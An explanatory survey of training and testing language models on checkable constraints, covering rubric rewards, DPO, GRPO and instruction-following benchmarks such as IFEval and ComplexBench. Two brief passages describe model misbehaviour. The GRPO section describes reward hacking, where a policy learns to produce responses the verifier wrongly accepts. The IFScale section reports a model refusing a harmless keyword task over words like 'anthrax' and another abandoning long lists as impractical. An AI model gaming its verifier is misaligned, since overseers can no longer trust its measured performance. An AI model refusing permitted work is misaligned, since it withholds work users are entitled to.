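# Training language models to follow explicit, checkable constraints: verifiable instructions and rubrics

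## What a checkable constraint is and how a model is trained on one

A large language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then train it to carry out written requests. Many requests contain constraints, which are explicit requirements such as a word limit, a term to avoid or a fact that the answer must include. Since 2023, researchers have written constraints as separate items, checked each item with a program or a second language model, and used the results to test models, choose training data and reward models during training. IFEval, a 2023 test set on which several later ones build, contains only constraints that a program can check. Later lists also cover content and tone, which a program alone often can't check.

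### One request and its four constraints

Suppose a shop asks a model to write a notice about a leaking kettle. The notice must have at most 120 words and exactly three bullet points, give the refund deadline of 30 June, and suit an angry customer.

The word limit and the bullet points are easy to check because one line of code can count the words and another can count the lines that start with a bullet mark. A constraint that a short program can check, with the same result every time, is called a verifiable instruction. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives an example of a prompt made entirely of such instructions. It asks for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon"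 and "wind".

Tone is harder to check with a program because no count or text search reliably separates a soothing notice from an insulting one. Researchers instead give the notice and the constraint to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the constraint is met. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training with lists of constraints, calls constraints checked by a program "hard" and those checked by a judge "soft".

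The deadline falls in between, because a program can search for the characters "30 June" but will reject a notice that writes "June 30th" and accept one that gives 30 June as the day the shop closes for repairs. Rejecting a response that meets the constraint is a false negative, and accepting one that fails it is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly produce false negatives (some treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers), while LLM judges tend to produce false positives. For example, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, report that on prompts with five verifiable instructions, a program passed 57% of responses on all five, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, passed 82%.

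The verifier is the program, language model or combination of the two that grades a response. A rubric, which some papers call a checklist, is the list of criteria the verifier uses to grade the response to one prompt. Each constraint in the request usually becomes one criterion. The rubric may also include criteria that aren't in the request, such as a rule that the notice must not tell customers to repair the kettle themselves.

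Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a rubric's criteria should rest on expert knowledge, cover the various ways a response can succeed or fail, carry weights that reflect their importance, and each make sense alone, without outside context. The criterion "suits an angry customer" does poorly on the last point because two graders could easily read it differently. The rubric for the kettle notice therefore replaces it with a narrower criterion, that the notice admits the fault and neither threatens nor blames the customer.

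Here are two responses to grade. Response A reads:

> We are sorry that the kettle we sold you leaks. You have every right to be annoyed. Here is how to get your money back.
>
> - Stop using the kettle.
> - Take it to any of our shops. You do not need a receipt.
> - Come by 30 June, the last day for refunds.

Response B reads:

> Notice to owners of the leaking kettle. Customers who ignore these rules will lose their refund.
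>
> - Unplug the kettle and let it cool.
> - Bring it to a shop with the original receipt.
> - We refuse all claims made after 30 June.

| Criterion | Verifier | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 120 words | program | met (51) | met (40) |
| Exactly three bullet points | program | met | met |
| Names 30 June as the refund deadline | program and LLM judge | met | met |
| Admits the fault, no threats or blame | LLM judge | met | not met |

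### From verdicts to a reward

Training by reward needs a single number for each response. The general form, which Gunjal and colleagues use, is a weighted average of the verdicts:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Some verifiers also give partial credit. For example, if the target is 50 words, Vasileva's programs give a 48-word response a score of about 0.96 but still record a fail.

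With equal weights, R is the share of criteria met, called the fractional reward. It is 1 for response A and 0.75 for response B. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so response A still earns 1 but response B earns 0. Test scores take the same two forms. The task pass rate is the share of prompts on which a model meets all the criteria, and the criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria it meets.

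Unequal weights let a developer prioritize some criteria over others. In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If the deadline is essential, the word limit and tone are important, and the bullet count is optional, the weights add up to 2.7 and response B earns 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. A notice that leaves out the deadline but gets everything else right would still earn 1.7/2.7, or 0.63, even though it fails its main purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses this weakness with a gate that sets the reward to zero if the response fails any essential criterion.

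### Why full compliance is rare

If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all k of them with probability pᵏ. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet all four constraints in the kettle notice about 66% of the time. With seven constraints, this falls to about 48%, and with twenty, to about 12%.

Harada and colleagues tested this formula on prompts with up to ten mutually compatible instructions. They multiplied the success rates of the individual instructions and compared the product with how often models followed the whole list. At ten instructions, the product was off by 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each instruction's rate was measured alone, but by only 0.02 when it was measured with the other nine present. The formula is therefore accurate if p is measured within the full list, because p for a given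 model and constraint falls as the list grows. In an extreme case from their coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 2% of the time alongside five others.

Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with up to twelve constraints and also found that failures on different constraints were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067. With eight constraints in a prompt, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average and met all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power predicts less than 0.1%, but the 41% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard constraints, and the strong models presumably produced most of the responses that met all eight. The calculation suits one model on one list of constraints and is misleading when applied to averages pooled across models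 and constraints.

A model's success on one instruction is not independent of its success on another when the two conflict. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) describe a response to eight instructions, one of which asked for JSON, a data format for machines. The model returned JSON and so broke four of the other instructions: a closing "Summary:" line, a short title, a section heading and all-lowercase text. Of the 231 pairs of instructions they tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. They report that around 12% of the remaining pairs failed significantly more often than the separate success rates predict, though their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. Their results probably differ from Vasileva's largely because of the choice of prompts. Vasileva's software discards incompatible combinations before testing, whereas Anand and Chattaraj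 draw theirs at random, arguing that nobody screens real prompts either.

### Training on examples and on pairs

Before training, a developer can use a constraint list to write prompts. Adding the four constraints to "write a notice about a leaking kettle" makes the request harder, and it also makes the answers easier to grade.

The developer can then have a model write several notices, grade them against the list with the verifier, and keep those that pass. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce such examples by adjusting its parameters so that each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the example becomes more probable. Response A would enter the training set but response B would not, so the model would not learn from B's mistake.

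A preference pair uses both responses, the better one and the worse one. Researchers can train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For the kettle notice, the method minimizes

loss = −log σ( β log[P(A)/Q(A)] − β log[P(B)/Q(B)] )

P is the probability the model being trained gives a response, and Q is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. At the start P equals Q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. The loss falls as A gains probability relative to B.

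*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model. Given a reward r and a penalty of strength β for departing from the reference model, the ideal policy gives a response a probability P proportional to Q·exp(r/β), where Q is the reference model's probability. Solving for r gives β log(P/Q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract the worse response's reward from the better one's, so the model's own probabilities, relative to the reference's, can replace the reward. We use the rubric to decide which response is better.

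### Reinforcement learning and the group comparison

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own responses, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. When the reward comes from a check rather than a learned model of human preference, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Tülu 3*. They trained a family of open models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and in the last stage rewarded only completions that passed verification. This corresponds to the weighted formula above with a single criterion of weight 1.

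Most of the rubric work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using their average reward as the expectation. Each response then receives an advantage:

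advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the policy writes four kettle notices: A and B from above, C, which is threatening and omits the deadline, and D, which apologizes well but has four bullet points.

| Response | Criteria met | Fractional reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
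|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The fractional rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, while the all-or-nothing rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Under the all-or-nothing reward, GRPO pushes B and D down as hard as C. The fractional reward ranks B and D above C, but they tie even though they fail different criteria, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so it treats D's good apology and its extra bullet point the same way. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls this reward ambiguity.

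If all four notices earn the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes from this that learning concentrates on prompts at the edge of the policy's ability, where rewards vary most.

Long rubrics make this a practical problem for the all-or-nothing reward. With 40 criteria and p at 0.9, a response meets all of them about 1.5% of the time. About 79% of groups of 16, the size Gunjal and colleagues sample, would then contain no such response. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which has 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per task, rewards the fraction met instead. Yet *AdvancedIF* (2025) directly compared the options and found the all-or-nothing reward best, with an overall score of 58.1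 against 53.6 for the fractional reward and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. The paper's tentative explanation is that the all-or-nothing reward matches how the benchmarks grade, and that an imperfect verifier adds noise to the fractional reward because every verdict changes it. The better choice probably depends on how long the rubric is and how often the policy already satisfies all of it.

Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO also reinforces false positives, which are responses the verifier wrongly accepts. A policy that learns to produce them is reward hacking, because its measured reward rises without the improvement the reward was meant to measure.

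### Showing the list to the model

In the training methods above, the policy doesn't need to see the rubric. The kettle request doesn't mention threats or blame, and only the verifier uses that criterion. A developer can instead show the model the list while it answers, with or without further training. Anand and Chattaraj tried this without training, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite raw instructions as a numbered checklist, with a note on which rule takes precedence wherever two conflict and a final instruction to verify every item. Across prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the share that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed the unedited lists best of the three main models tested, did not improve.

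## 2022 to 2023: from general principles to instructions a program can check

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using human feedback. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who first wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt from best to worst. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce responses with higher reward-model scores. They called the result InstructGPT.

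### One score for a whole response

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. For every pair of responses in a ranking, training minimizes

loss = −log σ( r(preferred response) − r(other response) )

where σ is the function that also appears in direct preference optimization. The difference between two scores is then an estimate of the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. If kettle notice A scores 1 point more than notice B, the reward model predicts that a labeler would choose A about 73% of the time. The number comes without a reason. Notice B threatens the customer and notice D has one bullet point too many, yet both could score 1 point below A.

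Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also answered yes/no questions about each response, including whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction, and InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on this question. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the model did worse when a prompt had several constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France". Labelers gave one answer per response, however many constraints the prompt contained, so the answer didn't show which constraint the response had broken. For the movie prompt, a list of nine correct films and a list of ten with one set in Italy would both have received a "no".

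### General principles applied by a model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can summarize what tens of thousands of preference labels jointly reward. They wrote down 16 principles about avoiding harm and had a language model apply them. In the first stage, the model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response, criticized its answer using one randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

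In the second stage, a model compared two responses under another randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the model assigned to the two responses became training labels for a preference model, which has the same role as InstructGPT's reward model. People still provided the labels for helpfulness. In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

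A developer could now read the principles, but they were the same for every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes a constitution, which applies to all inputs, from a rubric, which applies to a single input. General principles could not include requirements specific to one prompt, such as a limit of 120 words or a refund deadline of 30 June. The written criticisms in the first stage did identify particular faults, but Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, and the second stage again reduced each response to one score. A developer could not use either this method or InstructGPT's to find out which part of a request a response had missed.

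### IFEval's 25 types of instruction

IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in November 2023 in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, uses programs to check whether a model has followed a narrow class of "verifiable instructions". Each instruction must be atomic, meaning that it makes only one demand, and the program that checks it must be simple and interpretable. "Write 450 to 500 words" qualifies, but "Write with a funny tone" does not, because readers disagree about what is funny.

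The test has 25 types of instruction in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | use a given word at least twice; avoid a list of words; use the letter "q" at least six times |
| Language | 1 | answer entirely in Kannada |
| Length | 4 | at most 150 words; at least 25 sentences; exactly three paragraphs |
| Detectable content | 2 | add a postscript; include placeholders such as [address] |
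| Detectable format | 6 | exactly three bullet points; the whole output in JSON; a title in double angular brackets |
| Combination | 2 | repeat the request word for word before answering; give two responses with six asterisks between them |
| Letter case | 3 | only lowercase letters; fewer than four words in capitals |
| Start and end | 2 | end with an exact phrase; put the whole response in quotation marks |
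| Punctuation | 1 | no commas |

Each type is a template. For example, the word-count program takes a number and a comparison (at least, around or at most) as parameters, so the same code can grade many prompts.

### How the prompts were made

The simplest way to build such a test is to add several randomly chosen instructions to a request such as "write an essay". Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. The instructions may conflict, as when one requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. And if an instruction always has the same wording, a good score may only show that the model handles that wording.

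They therefore worked in four steps. First, they generated base prompts and appended one to three randomly selected instructions to each. Second, they showed a language model a few worked examples and had it identify illogical prompts, which they removed. Third, they used a model in the same way to rephrase the remaining prompts. Fourth, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. The result was 541 prompts containing 834 instructions, or about 1.5 per prompt. The instruction count comes from *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training* (2026).

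The random selection still shows in some prompts. In one, the user asks whether Tottenham Hotspur or Stockton had the better team in the 1987–88 season. The answer must have exactly three paragraphs, the third starting with "bonding", and must include the words "gao" and "hearts" as well as a postscript.

Some explicit constraints in the prompts also go ungraded because none of the 25 types covers them. In another prompt, the user asks for a five-line poem in lowercase that includes the word "Netflix" and rhymes AABBA. The types include checks for lowercase letters and the keyword, but none for rhyme.

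### Strict and loose checking

Strict checking runs each program on the response exactly as the model wrote it. The grading code from Google Research (2024) also counts an empty response as failing every instruction. Otherwise, a model could satisfy "no commas" by writing nothing.

Even simple programs produce false negatives. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". Suppose the model ends it with `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The double asterisks are formatting marks that most screens would display as bold, so the reader would see the right sentence. But the strict check fails the email because the text does not match the required phrase character for character.

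Loose checking runs the same program on eight versions of the response. These are the original and the versions made by applying one, two or all three of these changes: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line (in case it is a remark such as "Hope it helps."). The instruction counts as followed if any version passes.

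| Removed from the email | How the remaining text ends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the strict check) | `cake**` | fail |
| Asterisks | `cake` | pass |
| First line | `cake**` | fail |
| Last line | `Saturday.` | fail |
| Asterisks and first line | `cake` | pass |
| Asterisks and last line | `Saturday.` | fail |
| First and last lines | `Saturday.` | fail |
| Asterisks, first and last lines | `Saturday.` | fail |

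Two versions pass, so the loose check accepts the email.

But the loose check introduces new false positives, and Zhou and colleagues give word counts as an example. Suppose the model writes 130 words for the kettle notice, which has a limit of 120, and the first 12 are "Sure! Here is the notice for customers who bought the leaking kettle:". Without that line 118 words remain, so the response passes the loose check. That result is defensible, since the notice itself is short enough. The check is harder to defend on ordinary prose, because in Google Research's code a line runs until the next line break and can be a whole paragraph. A notice of 300 words in three equal paragraphs passes the 120-word limit, because removing the first and last paragraphs leaves 100 words.

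The cake email shows a similar problem. If the model adds "Hope it helps." on a new line after the postscript, the loose check deletes that line and passes the response, even though IFEval's instructions of this type forbid any words after the required phrase. The loose check also tests each instruction separately, so a response can pass one instruction because of its first line and another only when that line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore present loose accuracy as a complement to strict accuracy.

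### The first results and later saturation

IFEval reports both kinds of accuracy at the prompt level (the task pass rate) and the instruction level (the criterion pass rate). Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, in the second half of 2023.

| Accuracy | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
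| Instruction level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

Under strict checking, GPT-4 failed 137 of the 834 instructions, spread across 125 prompts. It usually missed only one instruction in a failed prompt, and the programs recorded which one. PaLM 2 S failed 369 instructions across 308 prompts. Zhou and colleagues caution against comparing the two models directly because their sizes differ so much. Loose checking raised the prompt-level scores by only 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for PaLM 2 S, so the choice of check affected the scores much less than the choice of model. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from corrected false negatives and how much from new false positives.

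By 2025, IFEval had become easy for the best models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025), which applies similar format rules to the calls that models make to other software, left out all-uppercase and all-lowercase instructions because models often scored 90 to 100% on them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025) reported a top IFEval score of 95.9%, but the same model scored 78.4% on a measure of reliability across rephrased and otherwise altered versions of the prompts. Part of the gap probably comes from the stricter measure, since reliability scores fall as it includes more versions. Still, a model that follows an instruction in one wording evidently may not follow it in another.

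High scores also make it harder to rank the leading models. *IFMTBench* (2026), a test of translation under additional instructions, compared 15 models' rankings on its own test and on IFEval. The rankings agreed closely across all 15, with a correlation of 0.92. Among the eight best translators the correlation fell to 0.65, though with so few models this could be chance. Google's Gemma 4 31B came first on IFEval, with 93.16% of prompts under strict checking, and fourth on IFMTBench. High scores are probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation was lower still, at 0.55, for IFBench, a harder program-checked test with 58 constraint types according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Following format rules and translating under additional instructions may be different skills.

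### Correct form without sense

A more basic objection is that a response can pass every check and be worthless. Surge AI (2025) illustrates this with a real IFEval prompt that asks for a short research proposal on how language evolves. The proposal must have at least 250 words, no commas and no letter "c", which rules out "communication", "change" and "syntactic". Surge AI offers a 16-word nonsense sentence about language shifting when "people talk different over long time periods and also birds migrate sometimes". The sentence obeys both bans, so repeating it 16 times, for a total of 256 words, passes all three checks.

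Surge AI supplies human-written rubrics to model developers and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but IFEval's prompts support it. In one, a user whose best friend drowned the day before asks for condolences that avoid the words "died" and "drowned". The reply "Congratulations!" would meet that constraint because it contains neither word. In another, the user states that a + b + c = 30, b = 10 and c = 5, and asks if a is 20. The model must answer with one of three set phrases, for yes, no and maybe. The right answer is no, since a is 15, but the program accepts any of the three. The sample prompt in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version of the test in a UK government collection, is a request to summarize the Wikipedia page on a medieval count of Tripoli. The instructions concern length, commas and highlighted sections, so an entirely invented biography could get full marks.

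Surge AI also argues that the grading method determined what the test covers. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this. They chose instructions they considered easy to verify or common in real use, and they list prompts closer to real applications as future work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) adds a limit that better prompts would not remove. A program that reads only the response cannot check whether a model followed an instruction about how to do the work, such as reading each file individually, because the finished text may look the same either way.

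Zhou and colleagues accepted narrow coverage because they thought the alternatives were worse. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a second group of graders may disagree with the first. Grading by a language model is only as good as that model, and may be biased. A program costs almost nothing to run, and two laboratories that use it to grade the same responses will get the same score. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses IFEval instead of a test graded by an LLM judge because IFEval's checks are done by a program.

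The objection applies much more to passes than to failures. A 300-word notice breaks a 120-word limit however well it reads, so a strict fail is good evidence that the response broke the instruction, except in cases like the cake email. A pass is evidence only that the form is right. This mattered little for a model like GPT-4 in 2023, which normally wrote sensible prose and lost marks on form. It matters more when developers reward a model for passing these checks, because the reward then doesn't favor a sensible proposal over the sentence about birds repeated 16 times.

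## 2023 to 2025: tests of open-ended instructions, many constraints and long conversations

A program that counts words and commas can't distinguish a sensible research proposal from repeated nonsense, so researchers who wanted to grade content and tone used language models as judges. A single score out of ten from a judge would come without a reason, a fault it would share with the score from InstructGPT's reward model. From late 2023, researchers therefore split each instruction into yes-or-no questions and had the judge answer every one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria "atomic" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, meaning that the judge decides only whether a response meets each criterion, not how well.

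### FollowBench: one more constraint at each level

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a simple request and adds one constraint per level, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, and level 2 adds that they must have been released before 1990. Some of the 820 instructions constrain content, style, format or situation. Situation constraints are background facts that should shape the answer, such as a small child at home. Others give the model worked examples to imitate, and each level after the first adds an example in a different template as a distraction. The rest mix these types.

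Programs check the answers to closed questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers to open-ended ones. GPT-4's prompt includes the instruction at every level up to the current one, so that it can identify the constraint each level added. It then returns one verdict per constraint.

Jiang and colleagues report the task pass rate, the criterion pass rate and the number of consecutive levels a model passes, counting from level 1.

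| Model | Task pass rate, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Criterion pass rate, level 5 | Consecutive levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Chat-72B | 73.8% | 54.3% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 2.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 59.9% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 53.2% | 2.1 |

GPT-4 met all five constraints on 61.9% of the level 5 instructions in FollowBench, so the paper is too pessimistic when it concludes that even the best models could follow only about three added constraints. GPT-4's score of 3.3 is the average number of consecutive levels it passed, starting from level 1. This is a better measure of how consistently GPT-4 succeeded than of the longest list it could handle, because a failure at level 2 stops the count even if the model then passes levels 3, 4 and 5. GPT-4 often passed higher levels after failing a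 lower one, and failed at the higher levels too only 42.2% of the time.

### InFoBench: 2,250 questions for 500 instructions

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, split every instruction into questions by hand. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions:

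1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Does the summary have two sentences?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and the key points?

If even one of the ten reviews is two sentences long, the answer to question 3 is no and the response gets 7 out of 8.

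The overall score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is

DRFR = Σ rᵢⱼ / Σ mᵢ

where rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response to instruction i meets requirement j, and mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i. This is the criterion pass rate over the whole test, so an instruction with eight questions counts four times as much as one with two. The 252 easier instructions, which come from an earlier collection, have 2.7 questions each on average. The 248 harder ones, which subject experts wrote for this test, have 6.3 and supply about 69% of all the questions.

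Qin and colleagues tested whether the questions help people agree. Three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with a single score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. The researchers converted both sets of grades into comparisons between pairs of responses and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.28 for the single scores and 0.53 for the questions. Some of the gain may come from the order of grading, because the experts had already read every response once before they answered the questions.

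With GPT-4 as the judge, a newer version of GPT-4 met 89.4% of the requirements, GPT-3.5 met 86.7%, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, met 78.4%. All six models did best on content and style, and worst on numbers and on linguistic rules such as a required dialect.

### ComplexBench: constraints that depend on each other

The hotel questions aren't independent. A response without a summary fails question 6, and it also fails questions 7 and 8, which ask about the summary. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, made such links part of the grading. Their test, ComplexBench, has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions, and its constraints combine in three basic ways:

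- together, as in a summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words;
- in sequence, as in a text that gives the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then the background to the painting, then its influence;
- by condition, as in a description of a painting that must be in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

An instruction can also nest these, for example by putting a second condition inside one branch of the first.

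Here is a conditional instruction in the same style. A shop tells the model: "Answer this customer. If the kettle is still under its two-year guarantee, offer a full refund. Otherwise offer a repair for £15, in at most 60 words, and end by thanking the customer." The customer bought a kettle three years ago, so the second branch applies. The model writes:

> We are sorry that your kettle leaks. You can take it to any of our shops for a full refund. Thank you for writing to us.

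| Question | Scored separately | Scored with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply treat the guarantee as expired? | 0 | 0 |
| Does it offer a repair for £15? | 0 | 0 |
| Does it have at most 60 words? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it end by thanking the customer? | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Scored separately, the reply still earns half marks for doing the wrong task. The word limit and the thanks were requirements for the repair offer, and a refund offer that happens to be short and polite hasn't met them. ComplexBench therefore counts a question as met only if the response also meets every question on which it depends:

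r′ = r × (product of r over all prerequisite questions)

A reply that offers the repair but is 70 words long would score 3 of 4 under either method. Under separate scoring, that would be only one point more than the reply that gives away a refund.

For tasks in sequence, every question about a later task depends on the answers about the task before it, so one early mistake can lose all the later marks. GPT-4 scored 0.881 on instructions whose constraints all apply at once, 0.766 on sequences, 0.765 on conditions and 0.675 on instructions that combine sequences and conditions. Part of that drop comes from the grading rule and would appear even if the later tasks were no harder. The rule brings scores slightly closer to human judgment. Scores matched people's verdicts on pairs of responses 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it.

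A model can also choose the correct branch of a conditional instruction by luck. Wen and colleagues found that in instructions with two branches, their annotators had made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have been right that often. They rewrote conditions until the correct branch appeared equally often in each position. They also grouped instructions that differ only in the condition, such as one about the *Mona Lisa* and one about a painting of a galloping horse, and passed a model on a group only if it got every version right. On nested conditions, GPT-4 passed 14.9% of the groups.

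Wen and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with over a million daily users, and found conditions and nesting mainly in the professional ones. Splitting an instruction into several turns lowered GPT-3.5's overall score from 0.682 to 0.652, probably because errors in early turns carried over into later ones.

### Constraints from real users and constraints by the hundred

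Researchers and their annotators wrote or adapted most of the instructions in these three tests. For *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) instead collected real users' instructions that contained several constraints, then extracted the constraints and sorted them into eight classes. *AdvancedIF*, a later test with expert-written rubrics, lists WildIFEval as having about 12,000 prompts and machine-written rubrics. Using real requests avoids odd combinations like IFEval's question about football teams whose answer must include the word "gao". However, a model writing the rubric may miss a constraint or add one that the user never stated, and the judge then grades against the wrong list.

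In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, an artificial task that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". A program checks for each exact word, so "customers" doesn't count as "customer". When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, or about 340.

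Distyl AI's project web page, *IFScale*, describes three patterns of decline and a bias towards instructions early in the list. The strongest models' accuracy stayed stable up to a certain number of instructions and then dropped more sharply, a pattern that *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) calls "threshold decay".

By May 2026 the test had become too easy. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Arize first repeated the experiment on three of the original models and got similar curves, with differences of up to about 10 points at 500 words. Newer models then reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists.

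| Model | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | very high up to 5,000 words |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about half the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | losses from about 750 words, nearly half missing at 2,000 |

Some failures came from models refusing the task or stopping early rather than losing track of the instructions. A safety filter made Claude Opus 4.7 refuse lists that contained combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize had to remove such words from the vocabulary. On very long lists, GPT 5.5 sometimes stopped partway and said the report was impractical.

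These figures are criterion pass rates, so a report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them and would get a reward of zero under an all-or-nothing scheme. Including a word is one of the easiest constraints, and one word rarely conflicts with another. Models score much lower on lists that mix different kinds of constraints, as Vasileva found with only eight. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions written for agents, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. Arize's results are good evidence that newer models can keep track of a long list, but weaker evidence that a model can follow 2,000 rules of different kinds, and Arize itself calls the keywords a proxy.

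### MultiChallenge: 273 conversations

In a conversation, a constraint may appear several messages before the response that must satisfy it. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a conversation of up to ten turns and grades only its reply to the last message. The 273 conversations average five turns and 1,232 words and fall into four categories.

| Category | Conversations | Example |
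|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 69 | The user first rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films |
| Inference memory | 113 | The user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes |
| Versioned editing | 41 | The user asks for changes to an earlier version of a schedule |
| Self-coherence | 50 | The model has said to register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi, and the user later suggests that only choosing a book remains |

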